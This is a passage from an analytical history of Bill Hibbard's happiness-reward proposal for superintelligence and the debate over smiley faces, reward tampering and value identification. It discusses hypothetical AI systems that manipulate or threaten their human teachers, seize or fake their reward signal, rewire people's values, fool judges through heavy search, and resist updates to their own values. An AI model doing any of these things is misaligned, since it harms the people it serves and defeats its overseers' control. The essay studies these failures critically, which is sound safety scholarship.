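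By 2008 Hibbard had returned to giving unhappiness extra weight and no longer mentioned Rawls in setting out the rule. He kept his 2005 claim that the principle would prevent a majority from oppressing a minority. The lowest-score rule does prevent this when the victim ends up worst off, but weights don't always. Suppose oppressing one person lowers his score from 5 to 2, a loss that the threefold weight counts as 9, and raises each oppressor's score from 7 to 8. With nine oppressors the weighted total stays the same, and with ten it rises. A larger weight only raises the number of oppressors required, which a majority in a nation of millions could still reach.

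### Six conditions

The conditions to which Powell objected were Hibbard's most compact statement of the revised design. He had posted them on 7 June 2006, asking Yudkowsky to criticize a strong version of the proposal, in which a superintelligence

1. recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as people change;
2. values people after death at the most unhappy value;
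3. combines scores in a way, "such as by averaging", that gives it no motive simply to increase or decrease the number of people;
4. gives unhappiness more weight than happiness;
5. models every person and what makes that person happy in the long term;
6. models how people's interactions affect the happiness of each.

Yudkowsky dismissed the list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". The request was still fair, since a critic who wants to show that a whole approach fails should address its best version. Under the conditions on recognition and modeling, the machine would know a great deal about people, but none of these conditions limits what it may do to change their judgments.

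The third condition surprisingly returns to averaging, despite Hibbard's warning in 2001. Counting the dead removes the danger he warned about, at least for people who score above 0. But averaging still doesn't achieve what the condition requires. Adding a person who scores 9 to the original three raises the mean from 5.33 to 6.25 without helping any of them, so the machine would be rewarded for creating people who are happier than average.

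If the dead are counted, the machine's effect on births can depend on how many dead people the count starts with. In the earlier example, two survivors score 8 and 7 and one dead person scores 0, for a mean of 5. If the survivors' scores stay fixed, the birth of a child who scores 6 throughout life raises the mean to 5.25. When the child dies, the mean falls to 3.75, which is 1.25 below where it would have been without the birth. Without discounting, 16 years of this loss cancel the gain from an 80-year life, so a farsighted machine would prevent the birth. But if the count starts with 998 dead people, the loss takes about 32,000 years to cancel the same gain, and the machine would try to bring about as many such births as possible. Hibbard didn't specify whether to count people who died before the machine existed, and under his second and third conditions that detail could decide whether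 the machine tries to maximize births or prevent them.

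## The dispute over tiny smiley faces, 2006 to 2026

A machine has to give scores to the right things before it can add up people's scores. Since the mannequin example of 2003, critics had doubted that Hibbard's machines would do this, and by July 2005 they were telling him that the machines would make huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that this objection assumed people could recognize humans and human happiness more accurately than superintelligent machines will, "which is absurd".

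Hibbard was probably right that a machine that outperforms people at everything else would also be better at telling a doll from a child. In June 2006, he and Yudkowsky argued about whether this ability would stop the machine from making dolls, and others have continued the argument since.

### The tanks and the galaxy

Yudkowsky had written a chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", for a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. The draft quoted the main passage of Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure, where a machine doesn't do what its builders intended. Yudkowsky questioned whether a neural network (a program with many adjustable connections that learns from examples) would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human face. If it did, and a superintelligence took its reward from the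 network, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

The faces are tiny for the same reason the mannequins were. A machine that adds up scores gets the highest total from whatever it can make in the largest numbers. If a recognizable smiley face takes a million atoms, the roughly 7 × 10^27 atoms in one human body are enough for 7 × 10^21 faces.

To show how a network could make such a mistake, Yudkowsky told a story about tanks. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay that returned to the dispute, gave a longer version. In the story, US Army researchers wanted a network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of empty forest, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it sorted the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, the network did no better than chance. The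 photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

This almost certainly never happened. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2008 that he had never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on independent researcher Gwern Branwen's website, collects versions that contradict each other. In some, the network has to separate American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. The network's clue may be the weather, the angle of the shadows, or the way a laboratory developed the film. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version from 1992 that already calls the story a "legend". Readers of *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also looked for earlier references but found none from before 1992. The most likely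 origin is a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about whether a difference in lighting might explain a network's success. According to the investigation, the researchers had built their data set in a way that avoided the problem.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a better example in 2011, when he also told another version of the tank story. A friend of his in Italy had trained a network to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner of the page were enough to separate the two sets. His friend checked and found that the network had been using those notes.

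The general point doesn't depend on the tank story, but the story makes the problem look easier than it is. The Army could have fixed its network by photographing tanks and empty forest in both kinds of weather, whereas nobody can photograph the objects that a superintelligence will one day be able to build.

### Could anything so clever be so stupid?

Hibbard answered the draft on 5 June 2006. He said he had never proposed using networks like the Army's, and complained that Yudkowsky was criticizing a hard-wired recognizer that Hibbard had already given up. His main objection was that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build recognizers that are more accurate than people and "will certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a public response, Hibbard called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required the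 machine to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

This is not a contradiction, because the 2001 design uses separate parts of the machine for the two jobs. The reward comes from an older, simpler recognizer, regardless of what the rest of the machine has learned about faces.

People are somewhat like this. A commenter on the 2008 essay pointed out that we carry photographs of our families, drink diet soda and watch *Friends*. We know that the photograph isn't a child, the soda contains no sugar and the characters aren't our friends, but we enjoy them anyway because the parts of the brain that produce enjoyment don't depend on the parts that recognize the difference.

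Hibbard also wrote that people can train even a simple network to tell smiley faces from human faces. That is true if the builders think to include smiley faces in the training examples, but the machine would have a reason to look for whatever else they had missed.

Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that Hibbard was imagining a machine that reads its program, sees what the programmers really meant and hands the program back if it is wrong. But "The AI *is* the code", he wrote, so it has nothing else to judge the code with. He thought a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, would also have learned the weather. He argued that people couldn't correct the mistake in time, because a young machine can't yet make molecular smiley faces and so never gets a frown for making them, and once it can, it makes so many that the frowns hardly count.

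Yudkowsky's claim about the galaxy-sized network is too strong. He himself argued that the rule a network learns depends on how it learns, and that a different network might well learn the rule about tanks. His stronger point was that Hibbard hadn't described any method that would avoid the problem. Hibbard in effect replied with a promise that future engineers would have one.

### Telling apart and sorting

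On 7 June Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky answered five days later that he meant friendliness, and explained his answer with a distinction that is the most useful part of the exchange.

A program can tell a photograph of a tank from a photograph of a forest by comparing their pixels. To sort photographs into the categories somebody has in mind, it also needs to know which differences count, and the photographs don't contain that information. If the Army had wanted a weather detector, a network trained on the same photographs and labels would have failed if it had learned to find tanks.

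Yudkowsky illustrated this with two small sets of data. In the first, the machine learns from 3 smiles labelled "plus" and 12 pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled "minus". It then becomes superintelligent and encounters 18 new things without labels, including galaxies, nanofactories and 3 tiny smiley faces. Two possible rules give these answers:

| What the machine sees | Label | "A person smiling" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
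|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles in training | plus | plus | plus |
| 12 other pictures in training | minus | minus | minus |
| 2 new human smiles | none | plus | plus |
| 3 tiny smiley faces | none | minus | plus |
| 13 other new things | none | minus | minus |

Both rules fit all 15 labels. The superintelligence can tell smiley faces from human smiles, but the labels don't determine whether the difference matters.

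In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also counted the possible rules. As a simplified example, a black-and-white picture of 2 by 2 pixels has 4 pixels, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible pictures. A rule assigns yes or no to each picture, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules. Each newly labeled picture eliminates half of the remaining rules. After ten labels, 64 rules are left, and for any unlabeled picture, 32 of them give yes and 32 give no.

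A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels. The number of possible pictures is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits, and the number of possible rules is

$$2^{\left(2^{65{,}536}\right)}.$$

A million labelled photographs fix a rule's answers for those photographs but not for any other pictures. A learner that considered every rule equally likely would have to see every possible picture. Real learners don't have to, because they favor some rules over others before they see any data. This preference, called inductive bias, determines which of the rules that fit the data the learner picks.

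The count is correct, but it applies equally to recognizing cats, which programs do very well. It shows that success depends on the learner's bias, but not that the bias will be wrong. A reader made this objection under the essay many years later, saying that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive biases. Yudkowsky's example also assumes that the machine has only the labels to go on. A machine that knows a lot about people could work out why somebody would label pictures this way, though it might not use that knowledge.

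### Learning from agreement

Hibbard came close to this point on 15 June. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify things as they do, and that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face isn't a human. He also accepted Yudkowsky's correction that he should say the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", because saying that it should recognize people accurately implies that the right answer is in the data.

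This is a good answer to the two sets of data. When the machine first comes across a smiley face, it can ask people for a label. Three more "minus" labels eliminate the rule about smile shapes. This works as long as people are around to ask and the machine has no reason to avoid asking or to influence their answers.

Yudkowsky had been pressing Hibbard to say whether he still stood behind his 2001 paper. Hibbard wrote that he would intervene if anybody tried to build a superintelligence from it, although he saw no chance of that.

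Yudkowsky thought the two-layer design of 2004, in which people's agreement teaches the machine what happiness is, had the same flaw, because the machine could fake the agreement. Instead of smiley faces, it could make tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" In 2008 he changed the example to a horde of things resembling programmers that say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

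This description of Hibbard's design skips a step, because the people whom the machine already recognizes would first have to accept the speakers as human. The trick works only if the machine already identifies humans incorrectly or stops responding to the real ones. Still, Yudkowsky had a point that the chain has to end somewhere. However many layers there are, some part of the program treats certain signals as a person's answer, and a powerful machine might find an easier way to produce those signals. The second layer makes early mistakes much easier to correct, but the program still needs a first judgment about what counts as a person agreeing.

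### "Magical Categories" and the wired smile

Yudkowsky published the essay on 24 August 2008. He used "magical category" to mean a simple word, such as "happy" or "good", that is supposed to specify all the behavior we want from a machine. He thought Hibbard's confidence came from two mistakes.

One mistake was to underestimate how complicated such words are. The *Mona Lisa* is obviously smiling if we are sorting paintings, but not if we are looking for happy people to look after. We switch between these meanings without noticing, because we know what we want the answer for. New technology also creates cases that no earlier example covers. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether doctors should stop feeding her through a tube. A machine could study pictures of every living and dead person in ancient Greece and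 learn nothing about that decision, because nobody there had to make it.

Yudkowsky called the other mistake anthropomorphic optimism. He argued that Hibbard had searched for ways to use the word "smile" that he himself would like. Counting molecular faces as smiles was terrible by Hibbard's standards, so it seemed stupid to him, and he assumed that an intelligent machine would never do it.

Yudkowsky then argued that the machine would be dangerous even if it identified smiles exactly as Hibbard would. It would behave well only while it was too weak to produce smiles except by pleasing people. After that, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies.

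Hibbard's charge of contradictory assumptions doesn't apply to this argument, since the machine makes no recognition error. But the argument is about smiles, and Hibbard had asked for a happiness recognizer that also used voices and body language. A good recognizer would detect that someone whose face was wired into a smile was in agony. So the wired smile refutes a design that rewards expressions, and the 2001 column can be read as proposing one. To refute a design that rewards the feeling behind the expression, Yudkowsky would have needed his older example of the euphoric drug.

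Some readers thought he should have used it. One called the smiley faces one of the stupidest possible examples and suggested a machine that puts a drug in the water supply to make everyone deeply content. Another worried about a universe full of smiling humans, even genuinely happy ones, rather than smiley faces. Their complaint was reasonable because the smiley faces, though memorable, draw attention to a mistake that better recognition would fix.

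### Shane Legg's objection

In the comments, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, agreed that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a bad idea because the goal was too shallow. But he thought intelligence depends on forming deep and reliable abstractions. He wrote that a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused faces with happy people.

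Yudkowsky answered that no example has a single deep abstraction behind it. An apple, for instance, is a red thing, a product of evolution and something people buy. He added that if the machine can tell smiles from happiness, that is bad for Hibbard's proposal, because the machine gets its reward for smiles and will go on pursuing them.

Legg thought Yudkowsky was underestimating what a superintelligent machine would learn. Legg knew that hemlock is poisonous only because he had heard how Socrates died. He thought morality could also be learned incidentally, since it comes up in soap operas, politics and phone calls from a friend who has just broken up with his girlfriend. In his view, a machine surrounded by people would need to understand their morals to predict them, whether its goal was to help them or get rid of them.

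Yudkowsky granted that the machine would predict people very well, but he thought prediction requires less than Legg supposed. If a man believes there is a diamond in a locked safe, a machine can predict his actions from that belief, whether or not the diamond is there. Similarly, it would learn what people believe to be right and what they can be talked into, including by bribes and bad arguments. It would not need to work out what they would consider right if they knew all the facts and had a long time to think.

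Legg has turned out to be closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about what machines learn. Developers train language models to predict human-written text, yet the models can discuss at length what a deceived person would want if he knew the facts. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that an unfriendly machine would never once think about morality, only about manipulating people. But Legg also warned other readers that a machine with a good model of human ethics won't necessarily adopt it as its goal, a point on which he and Yudkowsky agreed.

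### Three ways to fail

By this point the dispute involved three predictions of failure, and much of the later confusion comes from mixing them up. They are easiest to tell apart in a small setting, such as a nursing home where a recognizer determines a machine's reward.

The machine may learn the wrong concept. The recognizer was meant to identify happy residents but also accepts posters of smiling people, so the machine covers the walls with posters. A better recognizer would fix this. This is the failure in the smiley-face example and the one Hibbard answered.

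The concept may be right but only a proxy for what people want. For example, if the recognizer accepts only genuine human smiles, the machine might attach electrodes to the residents' cheeks to force smiles. A more accurate smile detector would not help, because the builders asked for the wrong thing. The drug is another example of this problem if they asked for pleasure.

Finally, the machine may understand what people mean without being motivated by it. In this case, the recognizer scores exactly what the residents and their families care about, but during training the machine has learned to pursue something that used to go along with high scores, such as good reports from inspectors. It could explain in detail what would be good for each resident, and it uses that knowledge to impress the inspectors. The builders would need a better way to get a machine to adopt the target they gave it.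 Improving the recognizer or the target would not help.

Yudkowsky emphasized each of these failures at different times. In 2008 he wrote that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data can fully mark out. That problem is mostly about wrong concepts. In the following years he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) more often stressed that a superintelligence would know what people want and not care. When language models proved to understand people rather well, the two emphases led to a quarrel about what he had predicted.

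### Rewarding an agent for making you smile

A 2022 post on LessWrong was about what exactly goes wrong in a very simple version of the proposal, and what the trained agent would want. In this version, you watch an agent through a webcam and press a reward button whenever it makes you smile, and training continues until the agent is generally intelligent.

The post's author didn't know, and guessed that most people were too sure. The author thought the agent would probably end up with many separate habits that had led to reward in the past, such as telling jokes when somebody is nearby, rather than one overriding desire for smiles or for the button. Some readers disagreed, arguing that training tends to favor compact solutions, and that a few simple goals plus a general ability to plan are more compact than thousands of habits. Another pointed out that a language model would already have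 learned from its training text that the button determines its reward. The author replied that people also know about the reward centers in their brains, and most don't make stimulating them their aim in life. Another reader, who had often used examples like the smiley faces, explained that they were meant as possibilities nobody knew how to rule out, not as forecasts.

This matters for Hibbard's proposal because he and Yudkowsky disagreed about what the recognizer would accept, but both usually reasoned as if the machine would then pursue whatever the recognizer scored highly. If reward only strengthens the habits that happened to come before it, we can't conclude that the machine would make molecular smiley faces or that it would love humans unconditionally.

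In October 2022 Hibbard's proposal itself came up in a discussion under an essay that criticized the usual case for AI risk. One participant argued that deep learning, the training of very large neural networks, had weakened Yudkowsky's position, because in 2008 it was far from obvious that a machine could learn a good approximation of human values before it became dangerous. An opponent replied, with some exasperation, that everyone had known all along that a superintelligence would understand our values, and that the problem had always been that it wouldn't care about them.

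The first participant answered that two kinds of learning were getting mixed up. A superintelligence will learn about human values as part of learning about the world, but this doesn't make it benevolent. Hibbard's plan was to train a recognizer while machines are still weak, then make it the goal of a stronger machine. Yudkowsky's claim that this recognizer would learn "smiles" and not "happiness" was about what weak machines can learn. A third person quoted the 2008 sentence about communication in support.

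Hibbard's defender had the stronger case on the historical question. The opponent accepted that the sentence was good evidence, and thought Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well the AI systems of 2022 picked up vague human concepts. But the opponent still expected Hibbard's plan to fail. People label what looks happy to them, so a recognizer trained on their labels will predict what looks happy, including their mistakes, and a machine that pursues the recognizer's score will become very good at fooling people. The defender didn't think the plan would work as stated either.

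### Barnett's argument and the replies

Matthew Barnett made the historical case more carefully in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He focused on what MIRI called the value identification problem. Solving it requires a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones and that people can consult. A machine that merely understands human values isn't enough, since it might lie or keep quiet. Barnett wasn't claiming that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand people, or that OpenAI's GPT-4 cared about them.

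Barnett argued that GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function, because it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He expected developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. MIRI's staff had repeatedly described this as hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, said the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room was a fairly realistic picture of AI.

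Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became dangerous, too late for anyone to use that ability. Some evidence supports this. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such good language skills so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Hibbard had expected good recognizers to be available by the time they were needed, and what has happened since supports his expectation.

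In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to an older essay of his on how hard it is to put a wish into words. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay, which was about the complexity of what must get into a machine's goals and made no claim about what a superintelligence could understand. Barnett argued that a function able to judge outcomes would at least simplify the task, because the machine would only need to care about that function. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect a function to a machine directly. He said it has to exist physically, for example as a person pressing a button, and a machine that investigates what really controls the button will discover that it can get the button pressed by drugging the person or building a robot to take over the button.

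This repeats the euphoride argument of 2003 but applies it to the judge instead of the people being judged. Barnett replied that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, and that people can use other AI tools to help watch and judge a machine. He was therefore fairly optimistic that the supervisors would stay in control.

How accurate a judge of plans must be depends on how hard the machine searches. A judge who wrongly approves one bad plan in a million will very likely catch every bad one among a few hundred. If the machine searches through a billion bad plans for the one the judge rates highest, about a thousand will get through, and the winner could easily be one of them. "About as good as an average person" may be plenty in the first case and far too little in the second. Barnett considered it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgment. He is probably right about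 an assistant that answers questions, but Hibbard's machine was supposed to maximize its score.

A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his main point, which was that many people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, and that current language models mostly don't behave that way. Other readers reviewed the post around the same time. One thought that people had changed their minds between 2007 and 2023 and that many had forgotten doing so. Another insisted that "Magical Categories" is about categories, as its title suggests, and not only about motivation. Judging by the 2008 text, this reader was right, because it contains both arguments but spends most of its length on the one about categories.

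### Asking the machine

One reader of the essay, who posts as TurnTrout, bet that a language model would not count a molecular smiley face as the kind of smile people want, then tested one and reported that it got the case right. Another reader replied that developers train these models to give answers that people rate highly, so a model would give the approved answer whatever goal it "really" had. A third objected that this assumes models pursue high ratings, which TurnTrout disputes.

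The test can show whether the model has learned the wrong concept, whatever its motive, because it can't give the approved answer about a new case unless it has learned where people draw the line. The test reveals almost nothing about motivation, since a machine that cared and a machine that only wanted good ratings would give the same answer.

Yudkowsky's comparison with chess has also become less convincing. In 2008 he ridiculed the idea of getting a chess player by showing a neural network winning and losing sequences of moves. A reader of the essay noted 16 years later that networks trained on game records now play chess, and that the leading program Stockfish relies on a network trained on board positions. Stockfish also searches ahead, so its skill doesn't come only from what its network has learned, but that learning contributes a good deal more than Yudkowsky expected.

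The strongest recent claim is in a LessWrong post, *alignment is proven tractable* (2026). The post argues that people can now convey to a computer what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which was impossible ten years ago, and that arguments about AI risk from before about 2022 need re-examination because they assumed this couldn't be done. The part about communication is largely right, and it removes much of the support for the smiley faces as a story about misunderstanding. But the title goes further than the evidence, because understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee following it.

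Not everyone would accept even the first part, that AI understands human values. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, call this an open philosophical question and instead study how well users think a model has picked up their values from casual conversation. Such user judgments are close to the agreement Hibbard wanted to rely on in 2004, and they have the same limitation, because a model could describe someone's values persuasively but wrongly.

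Today's models therefore bear mainly on the nursing home's first problem, the posters on the wall. A recognizer built from a current language model would very probably reject posters, dolls and molecular faces, although a machine searching for its errors might still find some. Such a recognizer wouldn't solve the problem of the electrodes, because recognizing smiles accurately doesn't make them a good thing to maximize. Current models do let builders choose a richer target, such as whether residents would approve of their treatment if they knew all about it.

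There is some encouraging evidence about motivation, because models usually act on what users mean as well as describing it, as Barnett rightly stressed. But this evidence comes from systems that people can still correct and switch off, and Yudkowsky had already predicted in 2003 that a machine would behave well under those conditions even if it would later turn on its makers. Hibbard's forecast that machines would not mistake a smiley face for a person has held up well, but he was wrong to think that this made the reward safe.

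## Hibbard's admission of error in 2012

In September 2012 Hibbard posted a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, on his university web page. He wrote that a machine built to his design "will maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" so that it can satisfy them more easily (Hibbard 2012). He found the same error in his papers of 2004 and 2008. He still rejected a claim that his idea would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, but he called the claim moot because he had now admitted the "true error".

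Hibbard had long seen some changes in people as a benefit. In 2003 he hoped machines would speed up the evolution of human values by making people more tolerant. In the 2008 paper, he expected artificial minds and upgraded humans to advise everyone else to resist their xenophobic urges. He didn't consider how much further a machine might go if changing people raised its reward.

### A learner that can work on its teachers

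Hibbard credited two sources for the general problem. One was page 239 of computer scientist Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which is about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for studying what a reinforcement learner with unlimited intelligence would do.

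The passage Hibbard had in mind also appears in Hutter's article *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their reward by "psychologically manipulating" their human teachers or by threatening them. He thought any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us, so the problem was not specific to AIXI.

A machine that gets its reward from a human teacher could get it by threatening the teacher, because a frightened teacher can still press the reward button. Threats would work badly in Hibbard's design, because the reward comes from people's happiness and frightened people aren't happy. This is an advantage of his reward, but it doesn't protect people from changes that leave them contented.

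Hutter also considered an agent with no people to manipulate, which might tamper with its reward signal directly. If its reward depended on survival, he expected it would probably resist, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. This is somewhat reassuring about a machine that would impair itself, as addicts damage their own health and judgment, but a machine that alters people's brains keeps its own abilities and so doesn't have this reason to hold back.

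Hibbard's other source was *Learning What to Value*, a conference paper in which Daniel Dewey (2011) argued that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximize expected reward, which doesn't match human goals. Builders arrange for the reward to arrive when people get what they want, and hope that this will make the two coincide. But whatever produces the reward is part of the world, so the agent can act on it too. According to a LessWrong post, *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, one consequence is that an agent that depends on human users for reward will seek to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. If Hibbard's machine recognizes people correctly, it can't get reward by replacing them, but it can make the people themselves a more reliable source of reward.

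The problem is easy to put in symbols. Let $s$ be the state of the world at some later time, and let $v$ be the standard by which people judge their lives at that time. The machine's reward is then

$$v(s).$$

People are part of the world, so the machine can change both $v$ and $s$, although its builders imagine that $v$ is given and that the machine searches for the best $s$. It will look for the combination that gives the highest number, and lowering people's standards may be much easier than meeting them.

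This remained an open question after Hibbard's note. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) asked whether a user can keep an arbitrarily intelligent learner under control, or whether such learners "inevitably find ways to shortcut their reward signal".

### Seven points or ten

Suppose a machine serves people as they are and brings their average satisfaction to 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. It can't get much higher because people want things that conflict. Two sisters both want their late mother's house, and their brother wants to play the cello brilliantly without practicing. The machine could instead raise the average to 10 by altering everyone's brain so that people are content with anything, including lying on the floor. They would still need food and a warm room but no concert halls, so assume this plan uses a fifth of the resources.

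*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, makes a similar argument about a machine built to satisfy human desires. To create a planet-wide utopia, the machine would have to satisfy people whose preferences are inconsistent and who often compete for the same things. It could remove both difficulties by rewiring people to desire nothing except lying on the ground.

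In this example the recognizer correctly reports 10, because it identifies who is human and the altered people really are content. A more accurate recognizer would also report 10. A poor one might have protected people, since a program that looks for lively faces and busy days would give low scores to anyone lying on the floor.

Hibbard's other safeguards don't help either. Nobody dies, so counting the dead as maximally unhappy makes no difference. Nor does giving extra weight to the unhappy, since everyone living has the top score. The reward has no term for cost, but the savings still matter because the machine can use them to keep people alive longer or to stop anyone who tries to reverse the operation.

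Most people would resist, and their misery would lower the machine's reward for a while. Suppose the average is 0 until the machine prevails and 10 from then on. If the struggle lasts $n$ years and the yearly discount factor is $g$, altering people pays whenever

$$g^n \cdot \frac{10}{1-g} > \frac{7}{1-g}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad g^n > 0.7.$$

At g = 0.9 the machine would accept three years of complete misery, and at g = 0.99 it would accept thirty-five. Hibbard wanted designers to strongly emphasize the long term so that machines wouldn't pander to short-term pleasure, but in this case that emphasis makes the machine more willing to fight.

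### Relearning from the people it has altered

Hibbard had a partial answer from 2006. He had said that most people wouldn't regard somebody with permanently active pleasure centers as satisfied with life. They would presumably take the same view of people who are happy to lie on the floor. Suppose people today would give that life a 1. The machine's choice then depends on what it counts as satisfaction:

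| What determines the score | Serve people as they are | Alter them |
|---|---|---|
| How content people feel | 7 | 10 |
| Today's consensus about a satisfying life, kept fixed | 7 | 1 |
| The consensus at the time, constantly relearned | 7 | 10 |

A machine that kept to today's consensus would leave people alone, but the recognizer in the two-layer design of 2004 keeps learning from people's agreement. After the operation, everybody agrees that being content with anything is satisfaction, and the recognizer learns this. Hibbard introduced relearning because he expected people, and the ways they express happiness, to change. Here the machine makes the change itself, and the operation leaves nobody who would object. If an inspector asked the altered people whether they wanted their old standards back, they would have little reason to say yes, because they would have no complaint about their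 present lives.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied a related problem in agents that act while still learning their values. An agent's existing values can affect its willingness to learn new ones, and can lead it to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong found a full solution for agents that work with probabilities over the values they might turn out to have. But he warned that this might be too restrictive, because nobody yet knew how to build general agents of that kind.

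A ban on changing people at all would go too far. If a machine talks a man out of hating his neighbors, it changes the standard by which he judges his life, and most people would call that an improvement. Surgery on the part of his brain that produces the hatred might have the same effect on his score. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two methods, so if surgery is quicker, the machine will choose it unless people's objections reduce its reward by more than the saved time adds.

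### "Make us smile"

Two years after Hibbard's note, Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example of this kind of failure in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine whose final goal is "Make us smile" paralyzes people's facial muscles "into constant beaming smiles". Bostrom called this a perverse instantiation, meaning that the machine achieves its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. According to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), programmers might miss the danger because they would picture a machine that tells jokes, since people's natural biases keep them from thinking of the other ways to produce a smile.

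Bostrom's example, like Yudkowsky's wired smile of 2008, involves no mistake about what a smile is. Recognizing happiness from voices as well as faces would prevent both outcomes, so Bostrom's example is easier to answer than Hibbard's own objection.

Bostrom also considered a machine with the goal of making people happy. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), this machine puts electrodes in people's pleasure centers. Better recognition of feelings wouldn't prevent that, although Hibbard could still reply that a life with electrodes isn't satisfying. That reply doesn't answer the objection in his own note if the machine changes what people find satisfying and then learns the new standard from them.

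In his 2014 book, Hibbard treated "perverse instantiation" as another name for the flaw in his 2001 proposal. He illustrated it with a drawing of a machine that earns reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps.

### What he put in its place

Hibbard replaced the old design with the one in his conference paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. A first agent only observes people and learns a model of the world, including a model of each person. A second agent acts, and it judges a possible future by letting the modeled people explore a simulation of that future and rate it by their current values. In the symbols above, it maximizes $v_{\text{now}}(s)$ instead of $v_{\text{later}}(s)$. Altering people then scores 1 and serving them scores 7, so the machine has no reason to alter them.

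Hibbard didn't want to freeze today's values, because he thought it would be catastrophic for machines to keep serving values that people had outgrown. The second agent therefore relearns people's values periodically. This doesn't restore the old incentive as long as the agent always judges the future by present values. However, judging by present values may give it a reason to prevent its own updates, which brings back Yudkowsky's flash-freeze. Hibbard proposed to build the updates into the agent's definition instead of leaving them to its choice, and wrote that he could not prove the agent would avoid all unintended behavior.

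Hibbard (2019) returned to the design in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, an essay comparing it with a new book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He agreed with Russell that nobody should use AI to engineer people's preferences. But he called it "an interesting question" how people today would rate futures in which their values had changed. If they would welcome some of those futures, his machine could still change their values.

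### Whose point did he concede?

Hibbard admitted an error that occurs even when the machine recognizes everyone perfectly. He continued to reject the smiley-face argument's prediction that the machine would mistake a picture for a person.

But his critics had already made that point. In 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a euphoric drug would satisfy the reward, and Schoon worried about tiny robots that adjust people's serotonin. Powell came closest in 2006 when he suggested that the machine could switch on people's "satisfaction centers", which is nearly the error in the note. In his reply, Hibbard relied on people's view of what a satisfying life is, without considering that the machine might change that view.

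Hibbard mentioned none of these people in the note and credited Hutter and Dewey instead. Yet Yudkowsky had pointed him toward Hutter in June 2006, writing that he would have liked to use AIXI in his chapter as "a mathematically clear example of a similar FAI [Friendly AI] problem", but that it would have taken too much space to introduce.

The mathematics may explain why Hibbard changed his mind when he did. His 2012 conference paper described much of the earlier work on ethical AI, including his own and Yudkowsky's, as "closely reasoned but not mathematical". He could answer a story about a drug by saying that an intelligent machine would know better. It is much harder to answer an argument about any agent that maximizes reward this way, because such an agent would alter people even though it knows better.

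Hibbard also conceded more than the modest tone of the note suggests. In May 2003 Yudkowsky had written that if he were given to proposing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture as "invariably fatal". Hibbard answered that prohibiting reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence". In 2012 he described his error as an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and his new agent no longer worked for a reward based on people's reactions. The Singularity Institute, whose guidelines he had attacked in 2003, gave the paper its prize for the best safety paper at the conference.

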